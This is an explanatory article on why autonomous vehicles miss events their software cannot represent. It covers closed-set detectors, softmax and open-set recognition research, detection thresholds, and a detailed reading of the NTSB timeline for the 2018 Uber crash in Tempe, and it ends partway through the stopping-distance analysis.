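# Why unmanned vehicles ignore events they were not built to detect

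## What does it mean for an unmanned vehicle to ignore an event?

An unmanned vehicle is a car, aircraft, vessel or rover that operates without anyone aboard controlling it. It uses sensors and software to monitor its surroundings and choose a path. The most familiar examples are robotaxis, such as Waymo's. Unmanned vehicles respond to objects and events that their software can represent, but they can continue past others that would make a person stop.

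Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), an account of the company's software, gives the example of a burning car in the road ahead with a clear lane beside it. A bystander understands at once that nobody should drive through the gap and that a fire engine will soon need the road. Software that represents only obstacles and free space represents this scene as a stationary car and an open lane, and may well send the vehicle through. One part of Waymo's software is there to supply the missing warning so that the vehicle turns around or takes another route.

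An unmanned vehicle ignores an event when the event should change the vehicle's path or speed, by the standard of an attentive person at the scene, but has no effect on either. The vehicle need not have registered the event, whereas a person who ignores something has usually noticed it and disregarded it. An event is more than an object, such as a mattress lying in the lane. One example of an event is a mattress working loose from the roof of the van in front. The software can accurately record both the van and the mattress without representing what is about to happen.

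Every unmanned vehicle has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to operate on its own, such as particular roads, areas, speeds and weather. A robotaxi that stays parked during a snowstorm because its makers excluded snow is not ignoring the storm. But the domain doesn't list every event that can happen under those conditions. A robotaxi can encounter a fire, a street fight or a loose horse on a dry city street at thirty miles an hour. A survey drone's domain might specify an altitude range and a wind limit, but the drone can still encounter a paraglider while operating within both.

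### From sensor to action

Between the street and the steering there are six jobs: sensing, detection, classification, tracking, prediction and planning.

Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* describes the three kinds of sensor that most robotaxis use. Cameras capture the whole scene but can misjudge distance. Radar measures the speed and distance of objects by bouncing radio waves off them, but too coarsely to tell an old tyre from a living animal. Lidar bounces millions of laser pulses off its surroundings to produce a three-dimensional map.

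Suppose a cyclist is approaching from a side street. Detection establishes that something occupies a particular place, in this case from a cluster of lidar points that doesn't belong to the road surface. Classification assigns it a category, "cyclist". Tracking links the detection to earlier ones, and the resulting record, called a track, gives a speed and a direction. Prediction extends the track forward in time. A cyclist six metres from the car's lane, approaching it at five metres a second, will enter it in 1.2 seconds. The category matters here because a cyclist, unlike a rolling bin, may swerve or stop. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, then slows the car.

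In the classic version of this chain, each step passes on less than it received. The software reduces millions of laser returns to a few dozen objects, each described by a label, a position and a velocity. The planner works from that summary, so it cannot use anything an earlier step dropped.

Current systems combine steps that the classic chain runs as six separate programs. In the design that Waymo describes, one network fuses the camera, lidar and radar readings into objects. A second, a vision-language model (a model trained on images and text that can describe a scene), interprets the scene as a whole. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate a path, and a separate validation layer then checks that path. The networks also pass each other long strings of learned numbers alongside the list of objects, so more information about the scene can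 reach the later steps than in the classic chain. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further by developing single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

The six jobs are still a good guide to what went wrong, whichever design a company uses, but the design affects how easily anyone can find the fault. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo's engineers can check whether something is missing from the list of objects. A single network that turns pixels into steering doesn't have to produce such a list.

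### Five points at which an event can drop out

An event can drop out at any of five points along the way. The example with each is invented.

1. The sensors do not register it. A child crouches behind a parked lorry, where no camera or laser reaches her.
2. The sensors register it, but the software detects nothing. A grey cable sags across a grey road, and the few laser returns from it pass for noise.
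3. The software detects it, then misclassifies or discards it. A man in a dark coat lying in the road goes down as a bin bag.
4. The software classifies everything correctly but has no representation of what the event means or where it is heading. Forty pedestrians, each with the right label, are all running away from the same doorway.
5. The software represents the event correctly, and another rule outranks it. A road worker waves the car across a solid line, and the rule against crossing solid lines wins.

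Only losses at sensing, detection and classification are strictly failures of perception. In the other cases, the vehicle has the right list of objects but still does the wrong thing, so the remedy is different. A better camera, for example, would not help a car that has already labeled all forty pedestrians correctly.

In the simplest case, the vehicle has no sensor that can detect the event. "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much," Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios. He was criticizing Tesla's reliance on cameras alone, but the point applies to every vehicle. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told Popular Science that nobody had thought to put a camera underneath the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

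The same article describes a failure of detection in which a Tesla hit a deer without braking. The driver said that the company's driver-assistance system was engaged, but a person was at the wheel, so this was not an unmanned vehicle. Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, suggested that the camera image had too few features for the system to pick out a small grey deer against grey pavement. His explanation is plausible, but it is an outside expert's guess from the footage.

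Small changes to an object can cause misclassification. At a workshop on unmanned aircraft, recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings showed that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a computer-vision system read it as a speed-limit sign. Somebody had designed the tape to fool the software, so the example doesn't show how often such errors happen by accident, but it does show that the software was not relying on the same features people use to read the sign. Unlike misclassification, discarding is necessary, because a vehicle that braked for every twig and snowbank would not get far. But any filter that lets a car drive over twigs will sometimes discard an object the car should have braked for.

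Understanding what an event means may be the hardest part. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that general vision software does "a pretty good job" with odd sights, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. Situations that require reasoning about people's intentions are harder. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a police officer making hand signals at a collision. The signal makes sense only in the context of the crash and the surrounding traffic, so recognising the officer and the raised arm is not enough.

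A vehicle is often right to let another concern outrank an event. In Mitra's example, a foam cooler falls off a truck on a busy highway while another driver is tailgating the automated car. Braking hard could cause a pile-up, and a car that drove on would look, from outside, exactly like one that had never detected the cooler. Rules can also outrank the right response. Waymo's validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and such a check could in principle block an illegal manoeuvre that the situation calls for.

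### What "programmed to detect" means now

Early driverless cars detected almost only what somebody had programmed them to detect. A programmer decided how to represent each object, and the entry for a vehicle might hold its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. Such an entry had no field for smoke from the bonnet, so that information was lost before the software began planning what the car should do.

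In Waymo's current software, training determines how objects are represented. In rough outline, according to Understanding AI, the network receives a recorded driving situation and predicts what to do. Training reinforces whatever produced the prediction if it matches the recorded action and changes it if it doesn't, working back through all the earlier stages. Over many examples, each object comes to have a vector, a row of numbers whose format no programmer chose. Some of the numbers may indicate whether the object is a fire truck or a tree trunk, and others where a pedestrian's head and arms are. Waymo has published little about this part, and the article infers some of it from a 2024 research paper by the company. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, explained the change by saying that driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer."

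So nobody writes the list any more, but labels and training examples still limit what the software can represent. Where people name the objects in the training images, the software learns the categories those people used, and the next section covers what happens to everything else. As for the examples, Riggs and Mitra both thought Tesla's networks might not have trained on enough deer from that angle.

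The training objective also sets a limit. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error over all the examples. If a kind of event appears in three examples out of ten million, it carries three ten-millionths of the weight, unless developers give it more. If it appears in none, it carries no weight. The network may still handle such an event because it resembles something in the data, but training has not tested whether it will. Waymo also trains its software in simulation with rewards and penalties, and this training likewise gives no weight to consequences that no reward or penalty covers. The validation layer adds written rules.

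Waymo presents the change as using data, in place of "brittle human priors", to determine what is relevant. That description is fair but incomplete, because people still decide where the cars collect data, what counts as good driving and what the simulator can simulate. The company also uses another model, called the Critic, to flag poor driving for retraining, so the range of events the software can handle grows without anyone writing new entries. But the limit of that range has become hard to state, because no one can read through a vector and see that smoke is missing, as an engineer could with the old list.

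### Where the comparison with people comes from

The belief that people cope better than machines with the unexpected is much older than the driverless car. In 1950 a group of ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, set out to advise the US Air Navigation Development Board on research for a future air traffic control system, including which jobs should go to people and which to machines. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), compared the two in eleven short statements. People seemed better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgement. Machines seemed better at fast and forceful responses, routine work, brief storage, deduction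 and computation, and doing many things at once.

The item on improvising rested on the argument that a machine has only as much flexibility as its designers built in, and will try only the solutions they planned for. That argument still sounds current, but the psychologists were careful about how far to push it. They called some of their statements little better than informed opinion, and added that they could not foresee what machines people would build later.

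None of the eleven statements is about noticing unexpected events. The praise for people in unforeseen situations is for what they do once they know they have a problem. Fitts and colleagues were pessimistic about people's ability to watch for trouble. They wrote that people with little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, so machines should generally monitor people. Later lists dropped this distinction between noticing a problem and responding to it. One set of teaching notes from Trinity University lists the ability to "sense unusual and unexpected events" as a human strength and the ability to "monitor specified (and infrequent) events" as a machine strength. That is nearly the same claim people make today about driverless cars.

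In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) replaced the comparison's two columns with a scale running from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise. She took the first three levels from Jens Rasmussen. Keeping an aircraft level is a skill. Finding and following the right procedure for an engine warning light is rule-based. The captain of US Airways flight 1549 used knowledge when he chose to ditch in the Hudson River in 2009. Expertise comes only from using such knowledge under very different conditions. As uncertainty grows along the scale, the advantage shifts from computers to people. Her reason is close to the one given in 1951. Rule-based algorithms include only the variables that designers could quantify and thought critical, and no designer can include every variable in an uncertain world.

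In her account of flight 1549, the aircraft's own computers trimmed the plane and worked out the best glide speed while the captain made the decision, so the case shows teamwork as much as human superiority. By her definition, a pilot with thousands of trouble-free hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures, so people also differ in how well they handle surprises. Her evidence about machines is also dated. In 2014 she said that a traffic officer's gestures were extremely difficult for a driverless car to interpret, and Waymo now describes using a vision-language model for that task.

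*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) quotes Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who reject such comparisons and call it a "false idea" that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a good approximation, arguing that people do automate a task when a machine surpasses them at it. For unmanned vehicles, both positions lead to the same practical advice, which is to measure performance again. The comparison is between a driver and the vehicle's developers. The driver has to deal with the event when it happens, in a second or two. The developers had years and an enormous number of recordings, but they had to prepare for the event before anyone knew what it would be.

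Olson thinks human drivers still handle new situations better than unmanned vehicles do. He told Tech Brew that even a sixteen-year-old just out of driver's education can reason through situations that are entirely new. He offered no measurements, and there is contrary evidence even for trained professionals. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) drew on a body of studies in which pilots failed to notice unexpected events that mattered for safety. The popular claim that people handle unplanned events better than vehicles therefore combines two claims that need to be tested separately. One is that a person at the scene is more likely than the vehicle to notice the event. The other, which is the only one Olson's example supports, is that a person who has noticed it is more likely to work out what it means and respond well.

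## How does a fixed set of categories hide what is not in it?

Whether a vehicle notices something unexpected depends first on what its software can report. A closed-set system can report only the categories fixed during its design or training. A detector for road scenes might have ten, such as car, truck, bus and pedestrian. If an object belongs to an eleventh category, the detector is "structurally incapable of reporting" that category (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026, *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*). If a sofa is lying in the road, the detector can only give it one of the ten names or report nothing.

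### When the software has to pick a name

The simplest closed-set classifier works in three steps. It turns a patch of the image into a row of numbers, combines those numbers into one score per category, and then converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the score for category i, n is the number of categories, and exp(z) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 100%.

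Suppose the categories are car, pedestrian and cyclist, and a patch scores 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, and their sum is about 10.14. Dividing each by the sum gives 73% for car, 16% for pedestrian and 11% for cyclist.

Now suppose the patch shows the sofa, which matches every category badly, so that each score is 10 lower, at −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, about 22,000, which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction, so the answer is again 73% car. The low scores showed that nothing fitted, but softmax removes that information because its percentages compare the categories only with each other.

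A common fix is to reject any answer whose top percentage is low. This helps when two categories are nearly tied, but it accepts the sofa at 73% just as it accepts a real car at 73%. Softmax "by construction cannot return none of the known classes", according to *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018). Networks that must assign a category to every pixel of a street scene have the same problem. *OpenGAN* (2021) gives the examples of a stroller labelled "motorcycle" and a street market labelled "building". Both mistakes matter for planning, because a stroller doesn't move at traffic speed as a motorcycle does, and shoppers can step out from between market stalls.

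Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave this problem its first formal treatment. In their example, a classifier has learned to separate dogs from frogs and birds by drawing a flat boundary through the space of measurements. Everything on one side is "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training images, and a raccoon happens to fall on that side. They called the danger open-space risk and proposed this measure of it:

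R = ∫ f(x) dx over O ÷ ∫ f(x) dx over S

The function f(x) is 1 wherever the classifier labels the input "dog" and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, far from any training example, and S is a large region containing both O and the training examples. R is therefore the share of the "dog" region within S that lies in O, where no nearby training example supports the label.

Suppose a classifier identifies cars by length alone. Every car in its training data is between 3 and 6 metres long, but it labels anything from 3 to 18 metres a car. That range spans 15 metres, 12 of which lie beyond any car in the training data, so the open-space risk is 12/15, or 0.8. If the range stops at 7 metres, the risk falls to 1/4, or 0.25. But a tighter limit also rejects some real cars, such as stretched limousines. Scheirer and colleagues therefore defined open-set recognition as minimising a weighted sum of open-space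 risk and errors on the training data, whereas ordinary training minimises only the errors.

### When the software can decline

Detectors have to search a whole image, and most of any image contains nothing of interest, so nearly all current designs can leave a patch unlabeled. Some score each category separately and make a yes-or-no decision for each. Others keep softmax but add a "no object" output, usually called background. The table applies both designs to the same two patches, with the "no object" score fixed at 0 for simplicity.

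| Design | Scores 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 | Scores −8.0, −9.5, −9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over three categories | 73%, 16%, 11% | 73%, 16%, 11% |
| Each category scored separately | 88%, 62%, 52% | All below 0.04% |
| Softmax with a "no object" output | 66%, 15%, 10%, and 9% for "no object" | Over 99.9% for "no object" |

With either of the last two designs, the sofa no longer becomes a car. It disappears.

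This arithmetic assumes that an unknown object scores low for every category, but some unknown objects score high for one. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors trained on the twenty categories of PASCAL VOC, a standard photo collection whose categories do not include elephants. Faster R-CNN, which has a background output, labelled elephants "cow" with a score of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93. The background output did not prevent these labels, because in practice these systems ignore whether background has the highest score. Background often outscores the right category even when a known object is present. Detectors of the YOLO family first estimate how likely a region is to contain any known object, and that estimate was also high for many unknown objects.

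A wrong label can also lead to a wrong prediction of how the object will move. If the label keeps changing, as it did before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the prediction keeps changing too. But a mislabelled object has at least been detected. For years the standard tests of how detectors handle unknown objects scored only the boxes they produced, so an object that got no box did not count against them. A detector trained on driving images produced no boxes in 59% of one set of test photographs.

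That figure comes from Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), whose *FindMeIfYouCan* measured both outcomes. They tested detectors trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, on everyday photographs containing none of the categories the detectors knew. People had already marked the objects in these photographs, so the researchers could check how the detectors handled each one. A detector's box counted only if its overlap with an object was at least half of the total area the two covered. The researchers then used various add-on methods to try to flag the boxes containing something unknown.

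Two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8, gave at most about 5% of the unknown objects the name of a known category, and the add-on methods correctly flagged at most about 6%. The remaining 93% to 96% had no adequate box. But when the detectors had trained on the PASCAL VOC categories, which include horses and dogs, and the test photographs showed similar things such as zebras and bears, they misnamed as many as half of the unknown objects. Detectors therefore tend to misname unknown objects that resemble a known category and to miss the rest.

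The 95% comes from test photographs with no cars or people, unlike ordinary street scenes, and a vehicle with lidar has other ways to detect a solid object ahead. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a robotaxi misses debris. *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions by inserting about 670 computer-modelled objects into real recordings from Waymo vehicles. It tested methods designed to handle unknown objects, rather than plain closed-set detectors, and still found substantial limitations. Even locating the unknown objects was one of the main unsolved problems.

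### How training turns objects into background

Detectors sometimes ignore unfamiliar objects because those objects never appeared in the training data, but often the objects appeared many times and the detectors learned to ignore them.

To prepare training images, people draw boxes around every object in the chosen categories. The training program treats regions without a box as background and lowers the detector's scores there. But street photographs are full of things nobody boxed. If "sofa" is not a category, the detector is trained to treat any sofa in the images as background.

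*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) tested how much this matters. The researchers trained a standard detector on a photo collection with 80 labelled categories, but used the labels for only 20 of them, then measured how many objects it found from the other categories. Its average recall, the share of objects found averaged over looser and stricter standards of overlap, was 10.9%. Recall rose to 18.0% when they took the background examples mostly from inside the labelled boxes, where an unlabelled object was less likely. In their full method, they cut out the labelled objects and pasted them onto an enlarged small patch of the same photograph, which looked blank and contained almost nothing unlabelled. They kept real photographs for training the detector to trace outlines, and recall reached 30.8%.

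The middle result is the best evidence that background training is a cause, because little else changed. But even the full method missed more than two-thirds of the objects, so background training is not the only cause. Resemblance also matters, as the standard detector's recall was 78.6% for bears and 0.4% for carrots.

A missing label does less harm when other objects of the same kind are labelled. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) deleted a random tenth of the labels and tracked how well the detector found the affected objects during training. The detector learned to find them from labelled objects of the same kind, partly forgot them each time it trained on the image with the missing label, and then learned them again. A detector can therefore learn to find an unlabelled car from the labelled cars, but it has no examples to learn from if nobody has labelled any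 sofas.

Developers have had little reason to stop letting unknown objects serve as background examples. *Large-Scale Object Discovery and Detector Adaptation from Unlabeled Video* (2017) reports that doing so with driving video had very limited effect on the detection of known categories, which is what the standard tests measure.

Some tests penalise detectors for finding objects that are not labelled. Deniz and Koçyiğit note that nuScenes, a widely used driving benchmark, leaves police vehicles out of its categories, so a correctly placed box on one lowers the score. The lidar study *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) also had to count boxes on unlabelled objects as errors. At one setting, the system accepted 1,536 close-range boxes that were counted as errors but overlapped no labelled object of another class and barely overlapped any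 labelled car. The study did not measure how many of these boxes contained real cars that the labellers had missed.

### Thresholds, filters and needless braking

A trained detector can pick out an unknown object and still discard it afterwards. Detectors typically propose about a thousand boxes per image, each with a confidence score, and discard those that score below a threshold. According to Montoya and colleagues, the usual threshold is the value that gives the best results on test images of the known categories, so unknown objects play no part in the choice.

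A better threshold would not solve the problem either. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) compared a standard detector's confidence scores for known objects, unknown objects and background, measuring how far one group's scores would have to shift, on average, to match another's. The distance from background was 0.530 for known objects but only 0.126 for unknown objects. A threshold low enough to keep most of the unknown objects would therefore also let in a lot of background.

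Thresholds also hurt the detection of some known objects more than others. When Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered theirs from 0.5 to 0.2, the number of boxes nearly doubled, from 143,012 to 277,291. Average precision, a standard accuracy score between 0 and 1, rose by 0.067 for pedestrians but only 0.010 for cars. The extra boxes were acceptable because a later step checked each one against the lidar measurements.

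More filters usually follow. Many systems wait until an object has appeared in several consecutive frames before they act on it. At ten frames a second, waiting for five frames takes half a second, in which a car at 15 metres a second travels 7.5 metres. Other filters compare sensors. Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered the confidence of a lidar detector's boxes wherever the cameras showed nothing of the same category in the same place. This raised the detector's overall score from 0.596 to 0.630, an improvement for known objects. But the check requires a matching category from both sensors, so an object that fits none of the categories may well fail it.

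Developers accept these losses because needless braking can also cause crashes. A detector that makes a thousand proposals per image, at ten images a second, makes 36 million an hour. If even one in a million were wrongly accepted as an obstacle, the car could brake needlessly 36 times an hour.

In principle, a vehicle should brake when the probability of a real obstacle exceeds B/(B + H), where B is the harm from a needless stop and H is the harm from hitting a real obstacle. If the collision is a hundred times as bad as the stop, the threshold is about 1%. A closed-set detector does not supply this probability, because it estimates only whether the object is a pedestrian, a car or something else on its list. A score of 0.5% for "pedestrian" is reasonable when the object is a sofa, but it is useless for deciding whether to brake.

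### Would more categories and more data solve the problem?

Developers can add a missing category, such as sofas, by collecting pictures of sofas, labelling them and retraining the detector. This works for the category they add. Dhamija and colleagues also observed in 2020 that extra categories seem to help detectors avoid mislabelling things outside the categories of interest.

The difficulty is the number of things left over. Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of how open a recognition problem is:

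openness = 1 − √(2 × training categories / (testing categories + target categories))

Suppose a detector is trained to recognise ten categories, and the vehicle using it drives where a thousand kinds of object turn up. If those ten are all it has to recognise, openness is 86%. Doubling the list to twenty lowers it to 80%, and a list of a hundred still leaves 57%. These figures make the situation look worse than it is, because the formula counts kinds of object, not how often each appears. The first ten categories may cover nearly everything a car meets in a day. But lengthening the list then helps less and less, since each new category covers something rarer than the last. Together, the many rare kinds form what engineers call the long tail.

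How a detector is trained can also matter more than how many categories it is trained on. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* describes a method that avoids teaching a detector to treat unlabeled objects as background. A detector trained this way on 20 categories found more objects in a separate set of videos than a standard detector trained on all 80.

The training data of vision-language models cover most things that have a name, but many perception systems still limit these models to a fixed set of categories by comparing each image with a list of names supplied in advance. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested six such classifiers on 50,000 images, running each image once with the right name on the list and once without it. When the cut-off for accepting an answer was set to keep 95% of the correct ones,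 roughly half of the accepted answers were wrong names for objects whose own names were missing from the list.

Miller and colleagues then added related nouns to the list. The classifiers became worse both at naming listed objects and at rejecting unlisted ones, presumably because each added name is another chance to be wrong. They also added 2,500 random strings of letters as decoys for unknown objects. For one classifier, this cut the number of wrongly named unknown objects from 50,000 to 22,872, but accuracy on known objects fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. These classifiers are several years old, and newer ones are more accurate. A model that describes a scene in free text doesn't need a list, but any system that uses one is limited by it, however good the model is.

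A longer list sometimes helps. *The Cost of Omission* (2026) tested detectors that take their categories as a text prompt. Adding the names of other objects present in the image improved one detector's accuracy on the original categories by 12.43 points, while adding the same number of absent objects did little. Using the full vocabulary still gave some further benefit. So the most useful names to add are those of the objects in front of the vehicle, but the vehicle lacks that information when it meets something unexpected.

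More data has a similar limit, because it has to be the right data. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add unusual objects to street photographs. Detectors trained on vast and varied data still missed some of them, and this depended more on where the object was than on what it was. Collecting images of more kinds of object would not address that, though collecting images of the same objects in stranger places might.

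### When every label is right

Even if the list included every kind of object on the road, the software could still miss how those objects are related. Suppose two people are pushing a stalled car along the right-hand lane. The software correctly detects one car and two pedestrians, all moving at one metre a second, but doesn't record that the people are pushing the car. From these entries alone, a prediction program could predict that the car will speed up, as slow cars usually do, and that the pedestrians will step onto the pavement. A driver coming up behind would understand that the car cannot accelerate, that there may be nobody inside to brake, and that the people will stay in the lane as long as the car does.

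Relations like this are much harder to list than objects. Thirty road users make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. In nearly all of these, the road users have nothing to do with each other, but in any one of them somebody might be towing, chasing, guiding or arguing with somebody else.

Some prediction programs choose from a fixed set of manoeuvres, such as keeping in lane, turning or stopping, and use softmax to divide 100% probability among them. If a driver is about to abandon the car in the middle of a junction and that possibility is not on the list, the percentages for the listed manoeuvres still add up to 100.

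Other programs learn from recordings how road users influence one another. Such a program could represent pushing without anyone having named it, in the same kind of learned vectors that Waymo's software uses for objects. But training for a low average error does little to encourage this. Suppose a program learns from a million recordings of slow cars, and people are pushing the car in twenty of them. If it misjudges each of those twenty by ten metres, the errors total 200 metres. Improving every other prediction by one centimetre removes about 10,000 metres of error. If training simply adds up the distances, that small improvement lowers the total about fifty times as much as learning to recognise pushing would.

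Developers can counter this by giving difficult or rare examples more weight. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling* (Varvarigos, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) tested this on a related task, labelling every pixel of a street scene, and found that uniform weighting slightly favoured over-represented categories. Replacing it with a formula that concentrates on hard cases raised the overall score from 69.63 to 69.88. The gain is small, but an improvement confined to rare cases would barely change an overall score. Before developers can give pushed cars more weight, they also have to find the twenty recordings among the million. They might find them by checking where the program makes large errors, but not by searching the labels, which describe each of those scenes only as a car with pedestrians nearby.

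## What did the software register in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes?

Public records show, in places to the hundredth of a second, what driving software registered before an Uber test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi hit another in San Francisco in October 2023. The Uber car detected the pedestrian several seconds before hitting her, and the Cruise car had been tracking the woman it hit for more than half a minute. In both crashes, the software failed mainly in how it responded after detecting the pedestrian.

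### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 on a dry evening, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's driving software was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. A backup operator sat in the driver's seat, so the car was not strictly unmanned, but the software was doing all the driving.

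The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's records from Uber. This table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
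| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

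The software can lose an event at five points: sensing, detection, classification, understanding and the choice between rules. In the Tempe crash, sensing and detection worked, since the radar picked up the woman from about 107 metres away, but classification failed. The software kept changing its label for her and never classified her as a pedestrian.

The wrong labels did harm because the software used them to predict movement. They need not have been fatal otherwise, since a car should avoid a bicycle as well as a pedestrian. The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions recorded so far) and a goal typical of its category. The goal of a "vehicle" in a traffic lane, for example, was to travel along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the history and treated the object as new. One position gives no speed or direction, so after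 most of the changes the software predicted that the object would stay where it was.

The pedestrian in Tempe entered the lane to the car's left 3.9 seconds before impact, and by 1.5 seconds before impact she was partly in the car's lane. The left lane is 4.1 metres wide, so she was walking at roughly 1.7 metres a second. A straight line through her positions would have led into the car's path. But between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, as she walked nearly two metres, the software discarded its record of her positions several times.

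The lost history only partly explains the wrong predictions. The "bicycle" label lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for her to walk almost another two metres towards the car's lane. The software had a usable history for most of that time and still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The NTSB does not explain how the software weighed history against goal, but here the software seems to have given more weight to the goal. After a change of label it predicted that she would stand still, and when the label lasted it predicted that she would move along the road, so in neither case did it predict that she would walk across it.

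The label "other", which meant an unknown object, made matters worse. In this respect Uber had an open-set system, one that can classify an object as belonging to none of its known categories. But the rest of the software could do very little with that classification. Uber's designers gave unknown objects no goal, because nobody could say where they were heading. The software therefore assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path, even though not knowing where an object will go is a reason to leave it more room.

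Even labelling the woman a pedestrian might not have been enough for the software to predict that she would cross. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because its design did not account for jaywalking. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman as one, and the reason is unclear. The investigators link this failure to the absence of a crosswalk, but they also write that the software could identify pedestrians and only lacked a jaywalking goal for them. The woman may simply have resembled several categories at once, since she was seen from the side with a bicycle behind her.

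These are failures at the fourth point, understanding. Jaywalking was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber had prepared its operators for jaywalking by training them on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, but it had not prepared its software for it.

### The last second and a half

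The software labelled her "other" for the last time 1.5 seconds before impact. It treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right, although she was walking in that direction. Three-tenths of a second later that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency.

The software then held back its braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for a deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried about false alarms and the violent manoeuvres they would cause. The operator was supposed to be the main protection in an emergency, but the software did not alert her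 when the delay began.

After the one-second delay, the software would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

This is clearly a loss at the fifth point, the choice between rules. The software still had the wrong label, "bicycle", but it had correctly registered that something was in the car's path and that a collision was imminent.

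The car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. If the brakes had responded at once, within Uber's limits, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Deceleration could build up at only 5 m/s³, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which, without the delay, would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little, because by then the car needed harder braking or an earlier warning.

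### Could the Uber car have stopped?

An earlier warning would have been enough. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres a second, and 7 m/s², d is about 28 metres. When the woman stepped into the left lane, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point where it hit her.

The formula assumes that the car brakes fully at once. Uber limited how fast braking could build up, which increases the stopping distance to about 41 metres. The car covered that distance in about 2.1 seconds, so it could have stopped within Uber's limit if it had begun braking at least that long before impact. The calculation also leaves out the time the software needed to decide to brake and send the command. Most importantly, it doesn't consider whether the software had a reason to brake. The software could have stopped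 the car from 74 metres away, but it was predicting that the object ahead would stay out of the car's lane, and a car that brakes for everything in the next lane is useless in traffic.

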